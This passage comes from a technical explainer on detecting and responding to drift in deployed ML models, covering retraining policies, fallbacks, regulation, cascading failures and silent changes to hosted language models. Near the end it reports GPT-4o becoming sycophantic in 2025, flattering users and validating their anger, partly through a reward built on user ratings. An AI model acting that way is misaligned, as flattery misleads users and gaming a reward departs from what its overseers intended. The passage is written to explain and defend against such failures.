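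Here $E_0$ and $E_1$ are averages over the old and new cases, and $Z_0(x)$ and $Z_1(x)$ are the expected losses for a case with inputs $x$ under the old and new relations. Suppose a group's error rate rises from 5% to 15%. If its current members would have had an error rate of 8% under the old relation, changed inputs account for three percentage points of the rise, and the changed relation accounts for the other seven.

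SHIFT searches for affected subgroups in one half of the data and tests them on the other, to avoid mistaking a chance result for a real one. If it finds a subgroup, it tests whether a shift in only a few variables could explain the fall in performance. It lists every variable that the data don't rule out, so with little data the list may include variables that had nothing to do with the fall.

In one experiment, Singh and colleagues moved a model for predicting readmissions from an academic hospital to a hospital that serves patients regardless of ability to pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points overall but by 15.4 in a subgroup with 41.8% of the patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits as a possible explanation for both parts of the change. The team then found that the two hospitals extracted this number differently. Once the team corrected this, the loss from changed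 inputs was no longer statistically significant. The apparent difference between patients was partly a data fault, which is another reason to check the data first.

A second experiment moved a model that predicts public health insurance coverage from Nebraska to Louisiana. Updating the model only for the affected subgroup, using demographic variables, gave an AUC of 74.8, while retraining it for everyone gave 73.0. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage is uncertain.

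SHIFT needs no causal graph, but it needs many labels from both periods. In a simulation with 2,000 cases, it detected a changed relation in a subgroup of about 8% of the cases in only 56% of runs. Singh and colleagues recommend at least 100 cases in the smallest subgroup. If that subgroup has 5% of decisions, this requires 2,000 labels. Collecting them at 50 an hour would take 40 hours, twice the example owner's deadline. SHIFT is therefore better suited to planning the repair than to choosing the first response.

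### Recording what experts expect

Engineers diagnosing an alarm spend much of their time finding out what colleagues already know. The engineer on call may not know, for example, that marketing planned a campaign for students. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) proposes recording such events in advance. Experts describe how each event would change the inputs, how certain they are, how long it would last and what the team should do.

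When inputs shift, software compares how well each recorded event predicts the new data with how well the reference data predict them. The ratio is the Bayes factor:

$$\text{BF}=\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{event})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{reference})}$$

Suppose 25% of payments normally come from students, and marketing expects 40% during its campaign. If 37 of 100 recent payments come from students, the Bayes factor is about 28, so the campaign is a much better explanation than normal variation. This doesn't prove that the campaign is the cause, because an unrecorded event or a data fault could produce the same pattern.

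Leest and colleagues have tested the method only on simulated events. It worked better when the experts' estimates were accurate or when the experts admitted their uncertainty. Even without the statistics, a shared calendar of campaigns, price changes and releases would give the on-call engineer possible causes to check first.

The four methods need different things, so a team's choice depends largely on what it already records:

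| Method | Labels | Causal graph | Other records | If something is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal system maps | Only for tracing a fall in performance | Yes | Lineage for each decision | Summary statistics give a rougher location |
| Counterfactual testing | Reference period only | No | Behaviour of each processing step | Unrecorded faults distort the estimates |
| SHIFT | Both periods | No | None | It can't run without current labels |
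| Recorded events | None | No | Experts' descriptions | It may blame the wrong event |

### Acting before the cause is known

The example owner's fallback takes 4 hours to activate, so the team must start it by hour 16 to meet the 20-hour deadline, even if the investigation is unfinished. Starting earlier can also be worthwhile. The fallback makes 30 extra errors an hour, while the model makes 50 if the alarm is real and none if it is false. If $p$ is the probability that the alarm is real, the fallback causes fewer errors on average when $50p>30$, which means $p$ is above 60%. The owner can estimate $p$ from an audit without knowing the cause.

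The University of Michigan's hospital did this in April 2020. It used a model from the company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused them three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) later measured the increase across four health systems, including Michigan's. Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Cancelled operations explain part of this rise, because they removed healthier patients. But if daily alerts had stayed at 953, the fall in patients would have raised the share only to 14%.

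The rest could reflect sicker patients, wrong alerts or both. Finlayson and colleagues attribute the problem to dataset shift, which they say altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues are more cautious because they didn't measure the model's accuracy. They point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt overstretched staff. That alone could justify the hospital's pause, though neither publication shows whether the pause helped patients.

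Not knowing the cause limits the choice of fallback. If the payment amounts might be wrong, a simple rule based on them isn't safe either. The owner should choose a fallback that doesn't use the suspect data, or send the riskiest cases to people. Automatic retraining should stop as soon as the alarm sounds, so that the next model isn't trained on possibly faulty data. The old model can keep scoring cases without affecting decisions, which gives the team current data while it looks for the cause.

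## Automating the response

Containment and repair have separate deadlines. Containment limits the extra errors, for instance by switching to the fallback, and must take effect within the 20 hours. Repair brings the model's error rate back to about 4%. It may take days or weeks, provided the errors made in the meantime stay within the owner's second limit, which applies to time spent in fallback.

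### Five responses, fastest first

The times below are rough, and depend mostly on what the team has prepared:

| Response | Drift it suits | Time to take effect | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the model's use | Harm confined to identifiable cases | Minutes, if people or rules can take those cases | The extra errors are elsewhere |
| Switch to a fallback | Any harmful shift, even without a known cause | Minutes to hours | The fallback relies on the same bad data or lacks capacity |
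| Restore an earlier version | A bad release, or a return to earlier conditions | Minutes to hours | The outside world has changed, so the old model is no better |
| Recalibrate | A change in how common each answer is | Hours, mostly waiting for labels | The model now ranks cases wrongly |
| Retrain | Lasting covariate shift or concept drift | Hours to weeks | The new data are scarce, faulty or soon out of date |

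Narrowing works well when one group accounts for the harm. In the earlier example, where one group had 10% of decisions and a 54% error rate, sending only that group to reviewers takes nine people at five minutes a case, compared with 83 to replace the model completely. Narrowing works badly when the model gives high confidence to wrong decisions. When fraudsters imitate ordinary customers, all 50 extra errors an hour are among the 900 decisions that the model rates as safe. Sending the 100 doubtful cases to reviewers still leaves 68 errors an hour, compared with 40 in normal times.

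A fallback takes four hours to activate in the running example. If the owner runs it in parallel all the time, without letting it decide anything, the switch takes minutes and prevents up to 200 extra errors. The parallel run also shows whether the fallback's error rate is still 7%, which matters because a shift that harms the model may harm the fallback too.

Rolling back to an earlier version is the natural response to a bad release, but it rarely helps when the outside world has changed, because the older model learned from even older data. It can help when drift recurs. For example, last winter's model may suit this winter. By hour 14 the team has outcomes for 8,000 decisions made since the shift, so it can test every stored version on them before switching. Running an old version requires its feature code as well as the model.

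Recalibration adjusts the model's scores without changing the order in which it ranks cases. It can correct label shift exactly. If $\pi$ is the old share of positive cases, $\pi'$ the new share and $s$ a calibrated score, the corrected score $s'$ satisfies

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'}=\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

In the earlier epidemic, the share of ill patients rose from 5% to 20%, which multiplies the odds of illness by 4.75. For a patient with a fever, this raises the odds from 0.42 (a probability of 30%) to 2 (67%), which is correct. But the team needs labels to estimate the new share, and labeling 300 random cases would only narrow it to between about 15% and 25%. Recalibration can't separate the disguised frauds from honest payments, because both now have the same low scores and recalibration preserves the ranking.

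Retraining can correct for the shift if the inputs still contain some trace of what changed, but new data may be scarce. Adding 8,000 new cases to a training set of a million older ones barely changes the model, because they make up less than 1% of the total. Training on the 8,000 alone discards most of what the model had learned about rare cases. Giving recent cases extra weight is a compromise, and finding the right weight takes trial and error.

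### Retraining on a schedule or on a trigger

Dasari ran 3,933 simulations to compare ways of deciding when to retrain. One policy retrained on a fixed schedule, another when the average error over the latest 200 cases passed a threshold, and a third when ADWIN signaled a change in the error record. The baseline never retrained.

Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times per run. A new model took effect after a delay of 11, 105 or 520 cases in the main tests, to allow for training and deployment. Until then the old model kept making predictions and no other retraining could start. The artificial data had 10,000 cases, with drift beginning halfway. The drift was abrupt, gradual over 1,000 cases, or recurring, with the relation between inputs and answers switching back and forth every 1,000 cases. Dasari also used streams of 50,000 cases from LUFlow, a record of network traffic, and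 from LendingClub, a lender.

When the model stayed frozen between retrains, accuracy after the drift on the artificial data was as follows:

| Policy | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule's lead under abrupt and gradual drift is statistically significant. Under recurring drift the triggers did better, since a trigger fires soon after each switch and a schedule lines up with a switch only by luck. That result is weaker because the error threshold's four-point lead could be chance (p = 0.14 after correction), the schedule still led on LendingClub, and the reported averages imply that the schedule and ADWIN nearly tied on LUFlow.

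Dasari reports that the choice of policy has an effect of 15 to 55 percentage points, but most of that effect comes from retraining at all. Among the three policies that retrain, the gap between best and worst was about 8 points on the artificial data, 13 on LUFlow and 4 on LendingClub.

The error threshold failed because it triggered retrains too early. With the shortest of the three delays, it used every retrain before the drift began. The threshold was 27%, and the normal error rate was 23.8%. An average over 200 cases varies by about 3 points either way by chance, so roughly one window in seven would exceed the threshold without any drift. Dasari had tuned the threshold on particular random streams, where it happened not to trigger.

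Longer delays improved this policy because it could not fire again while a retrain was in progress. With a delay of 520 cases, the average number of retrains before the drift fell from 11.7 to 3.7, which left 4.2 for afterward, and accuracy under abrupt drift rose from 49.3% to 71.7%. The schedule's accuracy stayed near 70% as the delay changed. In these results, the error threshold did at least as well as the schedule when deployment was slow, although Dasari recommends a schedule in that case. A minimum gap between retrains might give a trigger the same benefit without the slow deployment.

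ADWIN had the opposite problem and used too little of its budget. Under gradual drift, errors rose too slowly to produce a sharp contrast between older and newer cases, and the policy used only 30% of its budget. With the longest of the three delays, it used 23% across all types of drift.

Delay can also cause a schedule to skip retrains. A budget of 20 retrains over 10,000 cases allows one every 500. If each takes 520 cases to go live, every second retrain comes due while the previous one is still in progress. The system skips it without an error message, so half the budget goes unused. Likewise, a team that schedules daily retraining but needs 30 hours to train and deploy would get a new model only every second day.

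Dasari repeated the tests with a model that also updated itself after every labelled example. None of the 54 comparisons between policies showed a difference of practical importance. On the artificial data, accuracy was about 77% under every policy, including never retraining, and stretching the delay to 2,050 cases made no difference. The small updates had already adapted the model by the time any policy triggered a full retrain. On LendingClub, never retraining did slightly better than retraining on a schedule (71.5% against 70.2%), because a full retrain on a small set of recent loans discarded what the model had learned from older ones.

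These results depend on conditions that many systems don't meet. All the models were linear, so a full retrain and a small update could reach much the same solution, but this may not be true of deep networks. Labels arrived immediately, whereas in the running example they arrive after 6 hours, or 6,000 cases, which is longer than the entire period after the drift in the artificial data. The schedules were also frequent, equivalent to retraining every half hour to two hours at 1,000 decisions an hour. With a weekly schedule, the next retrain would come three and a half days after a sudden shift on average, and the example model would make 4,200 extra errors in that time.

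The study is good evidence against retraining at every alarm, but it doesn't support relying on a schedule to meet a deadline. To repair the model, the owner could retrain on a regular schedule and also whenever harm is confirmed, a hybrid that Dasari leaves to future work.

### Retraining when it pays

A fixed budget treats every retrain as equally worthwhile until the money runs out. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, instead put a price on both retraining and mistakes. Let $c$ be the cost of one retrain, $e$ the cost of one error and $N$ the number of decisions in each period. If the team retrains $r$ times over $T$ periods, and the model in use in period $t$ has error rate $R_t$, the aim is to minimise the expected value of

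$$C=eN\left(\alpha r+\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t\right),\qquad \alpha=\frac{c}{eN}$$

The example model makes 168,000 decisions a week. If an error costs £5 and a retrain £42,000, then $\alpha$ is 0.05. A retrain that lowers the error rate from 9% to 4% saves 0.05 a week, so it pays for itself in one week. If the shift is a holiday rush that will end in three days, retraining costs more than it saves.

The difficulty is that nobody knows the future error rates. The method forecasts them and then compares two totals:

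1. Score the models from past periods on the data of later periods, to see how each one aged.
2. Fit a simple regression that predicts the error rate from the time of training, the time of use, the gap between them and a summary of how far the data have shifted.
3. Turn each forecast into a probability distribution, because a handful of past models gives uncertain predictions.
4. Work out the distribution of total cost if the team retrains now, and if it keeps the current model, assuming that it follows the same rule later.
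5. Retrain if the 95th percentile of cost, written $Q_{0.95}$, is lower with retraining:

$$Q_{0.95}(C\mid\text{retrain})<Q_{0.95}(C\mid\text{keep})$$

The comparison uses a pessimistic estimate of each option, so a retrain with a good average but a serious risk of disappointing can lose.

Regol and colleagues tested the method on five real and two artificial data sets, over a range of values of $\alpha$. It had the lowest total cost on six of them. On flight delays an earlier cost-aware method, CARA, was marginally cheaper, so the abstract's statement that the new method consistently wins on all seven is slightly too strong. The electricity-price data show how it behaves:

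| Policy | Retrains, costly ($\alpha=0.9$) | Total cost | Retrains, cheap ($\alpha=0.1$) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based method | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| CARA | 0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| ADWIN at 5% | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

ADWIN retrained equally often whether retraining was expensive or cheap, because a drift detector ignores cost. The cost-based method adapted to the cost and came very close to the best possible result when retraining was expensive, but it retrained less than half as often as it should have when retraining was cheap.

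The method assumes that a new model takes effect at once. The owner can allow for a delay by counting only the savings after release. If the new model takes a week to go live and the shift will last two weeks, only one week of savings remains, which just covers the £42,000 cost of retraining. The forecasts are also based on how past models aged (over seven earlier periods in the main experiments), so they suit gradual ageing better than a sudden shift unlike any in the record.

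### What the new model learns from

Automatic retraining gives anyone who can influence the data some influence over the model. Suppose a fraudster makes 80 harmless payments of an unusual kind so that the next model learns to classify similar payments as legitimate. Those payments would be about one in 110,000 cases in a year of the example model's data, but one in 100 of the 8,000 cases since a shift. A short training window lets the model adapt quickly, but it also gives each malicious case more weight. The team can cap the number of training cases from any one customer or device, and include known past frauds in the tests so that a model that no longer detects them fails.

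Updating after every label is riskier still, because a bad label changes the live model without any check. The early labels may also be unrepresentative, as fraud reports are. Dasari's results favour such updates, but it is safer to apply them to a copy and promote the copy every few hours if it passes the tests.

A model can also corrupt its own training data. Suppose the example model blocks 50 payments an hour, of which 30 are fraudulent. A blocked payment never produces a fraud report. If the team labels all 50 as fraud, the next model trains on 20 wrong labels an hour. If the team leaves them out, the next model sees few examples of the frauds that the old one caught, and may start letting them through. One solution, as with refused loan applicants, is to let a random 2% of these payments proceed and count each of them 50 times in training. This gives only one outcome an hour, so the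 correction is slow and noisy, but it is unbiased. Where letting cases through would be dangerous, people can investigate a random sample instead.

Ordinary retraining on labels from another model needs similar care, because the new model learns the mistakes in those labels. Prediction-powered monitoring uses true labels to correct the labeling model's average error, but ordinary retraining includes no such correction.

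### A decision rule with limits

For the running example, a rule that separates containment from repair might look like this:

```
CONTAIN (every hour)
  if monitoring data are missing or late:
      alert the owner
  if harm is confirmed, or a warning is still
  unresolved 14 hours after the estimated onset:
      pause retraining until triage rules out a data fault
      ask the person on call; after 2 hours without an answer, go on
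      if an earlier version does clearly better on recent outcomes:
          restore it
      else if a few groups account for the extra errors:
          send those groups to the fallback
      else:
          send every case to the fallback

REPAIR (after containment, and otherwise once a week)
  if retraining is paused:
      wait
  if the last retrain began under 48 hours ago,
  or 6 have begun in the past 30 days:
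      stop and ask a person
  train a candidate on data that passed the integrity checks
  test it on the newest labelled cases, none used in training
  if its error rate may exceed 5%, or a group exceeds its ceiling:
      reject it, record the reason, ask a person
  otherwise go to RELEASE

RELEASE
  for share in 5%, 25%, 100%:
      give the candidate that random share of decisions
      wait for 300 outcomes
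      if 19 or more are errors:
          restore the previous arrangement
          block automatic releases until a person finds the cause
          stop
  keep the previous arrangement ready for 30 days
```

The 14 hours and the 2 hours follow the earlier split of the 20-hour deadline. The limits on retraining keep false alarms from using up the budget, as they did in Dasari's simulations. The system also needs a limit on how often it switches between the model and the fallback, or an error rate that hovers near the threshold will make it switch repeatedly.

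The test cases should be a random sample of recent decisions. If a candidate makes 80 errors on 2,000 such cases, its true error rate is below 5% with about 95% confidence. Repeated attempts weaken that assurance, because if each bad candidate has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 40%. The team should therefore count the attempts and collect new test cases.

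Gradual release catches faulty candidates that the tests miss. At 5% of traffic, it takes 6 hours to accumulate 300 cases and another 6 for their outcomes to arrive. A candidate that gets half its decisions wrong would handle about 300 cases before the first outcomes arrived, compared with 6,000 under full release. Each stage uses the earlier audit's threshold of 19 errors in 300, which stops about 95% of candidates with a 9% error rate. Over the three stages, this threshold also rejects about one sound candidate in ten.

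A slow rollout can also add errors if most cases are still in the fallback. The 5% and 25% stages take 19 hours together, and if the candidate is sound, the fallback makes about 500 avoidable errors in that time. Starting at 25% reduces this to about 160. In a routine weekly release, the old model is still good and a slow start does almost no harm, so the owner could use different stages in the two situations.

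### When a person or a regulator has to approve

Human review can delay the switch to the fallback by two hours, which causes 100 extra errors when the shift is real. A false alarm that puts the system into its fallback for 10 hours causes 300 extra errors. Review therefore reduces total errors if it stops more than one false alarm for every three real shifts. With two real shifts a year and a false alarm every six weeks, it probably will. But the owner can't let an alarm wait from Friday evening to Monday morning, so the system switches to the fallback automatically if nobody answers.

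That default is acceptable only because the fallback is reversible and its harm is limited. Some steps should wait for a person's approval, however long it takes: retraining when the cause is unknown, adding a new data source, raising a tolerance or a group's ceiling, and any response whose effects on people are hard to undo. The approver needs the test results, the evidence for the cause, and the authority to refuse. Without these, approval delays the response by two hours without providing any real review.

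In medicine, some changes also need a regulator's permission. A US law from December 2022, § 360e–4 of the U.S. Code, lets a manufacturer change a device without a new submission if the change is consistent with a plan that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already approved or cleared. The FDA's current guidance on such plans for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), is not binding. It recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and implementing them, and their expected effects.

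The more detailed December 2024 issue of the same FDA guidance says a plan should state whether software or people will make each change, and it suggests setting boundaries on automatic changes. The plan should also name the triggers for retraining, such as observed drift. If a change fails its acceptance criteria and the failure has no fixable cause outside the plan, the change must not go ahead. The FDA also asks what prevents someone from maliciously adding or deleting training data.

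One recommendation, useful outside medicine too, is that manufacturers compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. If a rule allowed every version to be half a percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could add five points of error, and no comparison between consecutive versions would show the total.

A significant change outside the plan is likely to need a new submission. A manufacturer that wants to retrain within days of an alarm therefore has to get the retraining and its tests authorised beforehand. In November 2024, an FDA official said the agency had authorised change plans but no adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive.

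The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring but not fraud detection. Under Article 43, a system that is substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn in use, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and included it in the technical documentation. Under Recital 128, this covers systems "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", provided the first assessment examined the changes.

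The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amends a different paragraph of Article 43 and leaves this rule unchanged, but it postpones the requirements that the assessment checks. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterward. A lender that keeps an older model running will need to know whether retraining it counts as such a change.

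## Handling drift that spreads between systems and organisations

The owner in the running example controls the model, its monitor and its fallback. But many models depend on parts that somebody else controls, such as another team's predictions, a shared database or a model on another company's servers. In cascading drift, a shift or fault in one of these parts changes the inputs to others and degrades them in turn.

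### Four routes between systems

Drift spreads most simply when one model's output is another model's input. Suppose the example model screens card payments and uses a risk score that another company's model calculates for each customer's device. If that model drifts, the example model's inputs shift even though the payments have not changed.

Models can also share a data source, so one fault reaches all of them at once. According to Larsen and Moghaddam, Uber's machine-learning platform managed over 5,000 models in production and a store of more than 20,000 features. A fault in one popular feature could set off alarms for many teams, and each team might look for the cause in its own model.

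A repair can cause drift too. Suppose a fault raises the device scores, which run from 0 to 100, by 10 points. After retraining, the owner blocks payments above 70 instead of 60. When the supplier fixes the fault, the scores drop by 10 points. Payments that score between 60 and 70 now go through, although the owner would have blocked them before the fault.

Finally, a model's outputs can return as its own training data. Suppose the owner of a fraud model shares its list of blocked cards with other payment firms, which treat it as a list of known frauds. If the model starts to block honest customers, the other firms' next models learn to block them too. If the owner then trains on those firms' lists, its own model's mistakes will look like independent confirmation.

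Fixing a fault at its source is enough only if no other system has adapted to it. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) makes this distinction for software that several AI coding agents edit at once. In a hypothetical example, one agent's change makes a billing period leave out its last day. A second agent then changes its own function to match, so that it counts 30 days in March. Undoing the first change now leaves the second agent's function wrong.

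In Russo's model, such faults keep spreading once each faulty change passes the fault to more than one other change on average. Thirteen of the 2,731 code repositories in the study contained 42.5% of the 33,105 changes. Under the model, a fault would keep spreading there if it crossed one in 20 of the links between overlapping changes. The calculation is based on opportunities for spread, not actual faults, and it covers code rather than deployed models. Still, it is a reason to watch the most widely shared features most closely.

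### A transport network with a drifting detector

The city transport network of Larsen and Moghaddam is a constructed scenario, not a measured incident. It has four AI components:

- a route planner that retrains continuously on traffic data
- a demand predictor for bus, tram and bike-sharing operators
- an anomaly detector that watches the network for safety problems
- a platform through which the operators share anonymised features

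The route planner uses demand predictions and can recalculate routes after a safety alert. In the scenario, the anomaly detector drifts and raises false alerts, so the planner adds needless detours. Service gets worse for passengers, including those of operators that have nothing to do with the detector.

Larsen and Moghaddam give no figures, but a small fault in the detector could delay many passengers. Suppose it makes 1,000 checks an hour and its false alerts rise from 1 to 10 an hour. If each alert diverts three vehicles carrying 40 passengers each, the nine extra alerts delay 1,080 people an hour.

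The planner's own error monitor could easily miss this. Its retraining trigger depends on the gap between predicted and actual journey times, and a needless detour that takes exactly as long as predicted adds nothing to that gap. The rule that requires three shifted features may not fire either, because the alerts could count as only one feature. Somebody has to measure the result at the end of the chain, such as the share of detours that were unnecessary.

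Larsen and Moghaddam would record the dependencies in a diagram that traces data across operators. This helps the detector's team see whom to warn, but the warning may still arrive too late.

### How 14 hours can become 42

Suppose three systems run in series and each reacts only to its own inputs. The earlier two-standard-deviation rule allows each one 14 hours to reach its fallback (12 to wait and 2 to switch). If visibly abnormal data passed straight through, all three would start their 12-hour waits at the same time and switch by hour 14.

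A system's outputs can be wrong and still have their usual distribution. The next system's monitor then detects nothing until the first system switches to its fallback, which changes the data the next system receives. In that case the first system switches at hour 14, the second at hour 28 and the third at hour 42, because each later system's clock starts only when the system before it switches.

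If system $i$ waits $w_i$ hours and takes $a_i$ hours to switch, the total for separate reactions is

$$T_{\text{separate}}=\sum_{i=1}^{3}(w_i+a_i)=3\times(12+2)=42$$

Suppose instead that the first system forwards its alarm to both of the others, which takes $f$ hours, and all three switch at the same time:

$$T_{\text{forwarded}}=w_1+f+\max_i a_i=12+0.25+2=14.25$$

If the last system were the example model, with an error rate of 9% from the start, forwarding would cut its extra errors from 2,100 to about 710. Even if each system could switch only after the one before it, the whole chain would switch in about 18 hours.

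Forwarding also spreads false alarms. If each of the three monitors raises and forwards one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the last system receives one about every two weeks instead of every six. That system's owner should therefore treat a forwarded alarm as a warning. In the running example, five reviewers can audit 300 decisions in 5 hours while other staff prepare the fallback. If the alarm arrives at hour 12.25 and the decision takes 2 hours after the audit, the switch happens just after hour 19, within the 20-hour deadline.

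### When responses cause new shifts

Teams that respond separately to the same drift can overcorrect. Suppose a journey-time estimate passes through two models run by different teams and comes out 10 minutes too high. Both teams notice and retrain overnight, and each model learns to subtract 10 minutes. In the morning the estimate is 10 minutes too low. If both teams correct the full error again, the estimate will again be 10 minutes too high. Retraining only one of the models would have fixed the original error.

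The safest order is to repair the origin first and then retrain the systems that depend on it, one at a time. This is slow, because if each retrain takes a day, three systems take three days, and fallbacks must stay in use until then. Downstream teams should also pause automatic retraining as soon as an upstream alarm arrives.

Fallbacks can also interfere with each other. If two systems each need 83 reviewers and share a pool of 100, each plan looks adequate by itself, but together they need 166. In the transport network, if every operator reverted to a fixed timetable at once, passengers might crowd onto other lines, and the fallbacks would then have caused a shift in the demand predictor's data.

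Switching back from a fallback to the model is another shift, so operators should stagger it. They should also label each output as produced by a model or a fallback, so that other teams can keep fallback outputs out of their training data and expect the change when the model returns. Larsen and Moghaddam also want every rollback policy to list its implications for downstream data, which is sensible because restoring an old model changes outputs as abruptly as releasing a new one.

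### Hosted models that change

A company that uses a language model through an API relies on a model running on a supplier's servers. The supplier can change the model's weights, standing instructions, safety filters or hardware without telling the company. It can also quantize the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely to save money.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined what nine suppliers disclose about such changes:

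| Practice | Suppliers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offer dated or versioned model names | 9 |
| Publish release notes | 8 |
| Document a name that stays fixed to one version | 5 |
| List which version each general name points to | 2 |
| Flag safety-relevant changes in the release notes | 2 |
| Let outsiders verify that the API serves the version in the safety report | 0 |

A supplier can point a general name, or alias, to a new model without any change in the customer's code. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months. The same model can also differ between hosts. Of seven hosting companies, only Together AI disclosed quantization for each model. One person did the scoring, and a co-author audited the evidence. All the evidence was public, so some suppliers may tell their customers more in private.

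Even an announced model upgrade can be a large shift for the systems that depend on the model. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that when two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus judged the same research papers, Opus 4.6 accepted 95% of them and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. When both were told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, the rates were still 92% and 12%. A conference that switched versions halfway through reviewing would treat early and late submissions very differently.

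Customers can't always stay on the old version, because suppliers retire models on a schedule. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes that customers treat each upgrade like any other software dependency, with written requirements, tests for each category of risk and an automatic gate that blocks any version that fails. The gate works for upgrades the customer chooses, but it can't stop a supplier from changing a model without changing its name.

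*RADE* (2026) offers a simple measure for such tests. If $g_t(x)$ is the outcome that version $t$ gives for request $x$, such as an answer or a refusal, then

$$D_{t,t+1}=P\big(g_t(x)\neq g_{t+1}(x)\big)$$

The team estimates $D$ as the share of a fixed set of requests whose outcome changes. This share needs a baseline, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises research from 2023 in which unchanged versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, respectively. $D$ also does not show whether a model has become worse. If 30 of 1,000 answers went from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, $D$ would be 6% but the error rate would stay the same.

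### Do models change under a fixed name?

The evidence that models change under a fixed version name is weaker than the usual examples suggest. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023 "without any version change". But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that these figures come from two explicitly different versions.

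*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o as its evaluator. Eight runs in May showed a strong effect, and eight identical runs in June showed none. The paper calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation, but a change in the serving software could also have caused the difference.

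*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a model's behaviour changed between June and August under the same model name, the most specific one the supplier offered. One component of the measured bias halved while another stayed exactly the same. The model also went from using extended reasoning in 59% of runs to using it in all of them. A customer who tracked only one overall score might have missed these changes.

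*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, July 2026) uses "drift" to mean the distance between a model's answer and an expert's reference answer, not change over time, so it doesn't address how drift spreads between systems. Forty-seven people each rated ten models on 62 questions, giving 29,140 ratings. Eight models deviated from the references by 78% to 81%, while Claude deviated by 47% and Gemini by 49%. A high deviation doesn't necessarily mean a wrong answer, because an open question can have several good answers. The study is a snapshot of models from the winter of 2025–26 and leaves tracking over time to future work.

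### Two supplier incidents in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of serious quality problems in 2025, and the accounts include enough dates to reconstruct most of each company's response. In April, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger. In August and September, three overlapping infrastructure faults degraded Anthropic's Claude models.

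| Fault | Onset | Detection | First fix | Repair complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | 24 April | By 27 April | Late on 27 April | About 29 April |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Investigation began in late August | 4 September | 16 September, or 18 September on Amazon Bedrock |
| Corrupted Claude output | 25 August | By 2 September | 2 September | 2 September |
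| Claude compiler fault | 25 or 26 August | By 4 September | 4 September, for Haiku 3.5 | 12 September, for Opus 3 |

OpenAI took about five days to detect and fix the sycophancy in GPT‑4o, and detection took up to three of them. Its staff first contained the problem by changing the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, which reduced the harm quickly. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a fast response left very many people exposed.

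OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing didn't stop the update. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the evaluations and user tests, and later called this the wrong decision.

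The model's own outputs had also fed back into its training, through a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, so their ratings contributed to the problem and were also a poor way to detect it.

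Anthropic's routing fault lasted much longer. The first fix came 30 days after the fault began and had fully reached Anthropic's own platform after 42 days. The fault at first affected only 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Even if every affected answer had been wrong, an error rate of 4% would have risen to only about 4.8%. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

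Average figures understated the harm to some customers because once the system had sent a user's request to the wrong server, it tended to send follow-up requests there too. About 30% of active Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

The compiler fault shows that a repair can expose a problem an earlier fix had hidden. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a bug that sometimes dropped the most likely next word. In August they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second, deeper bug.

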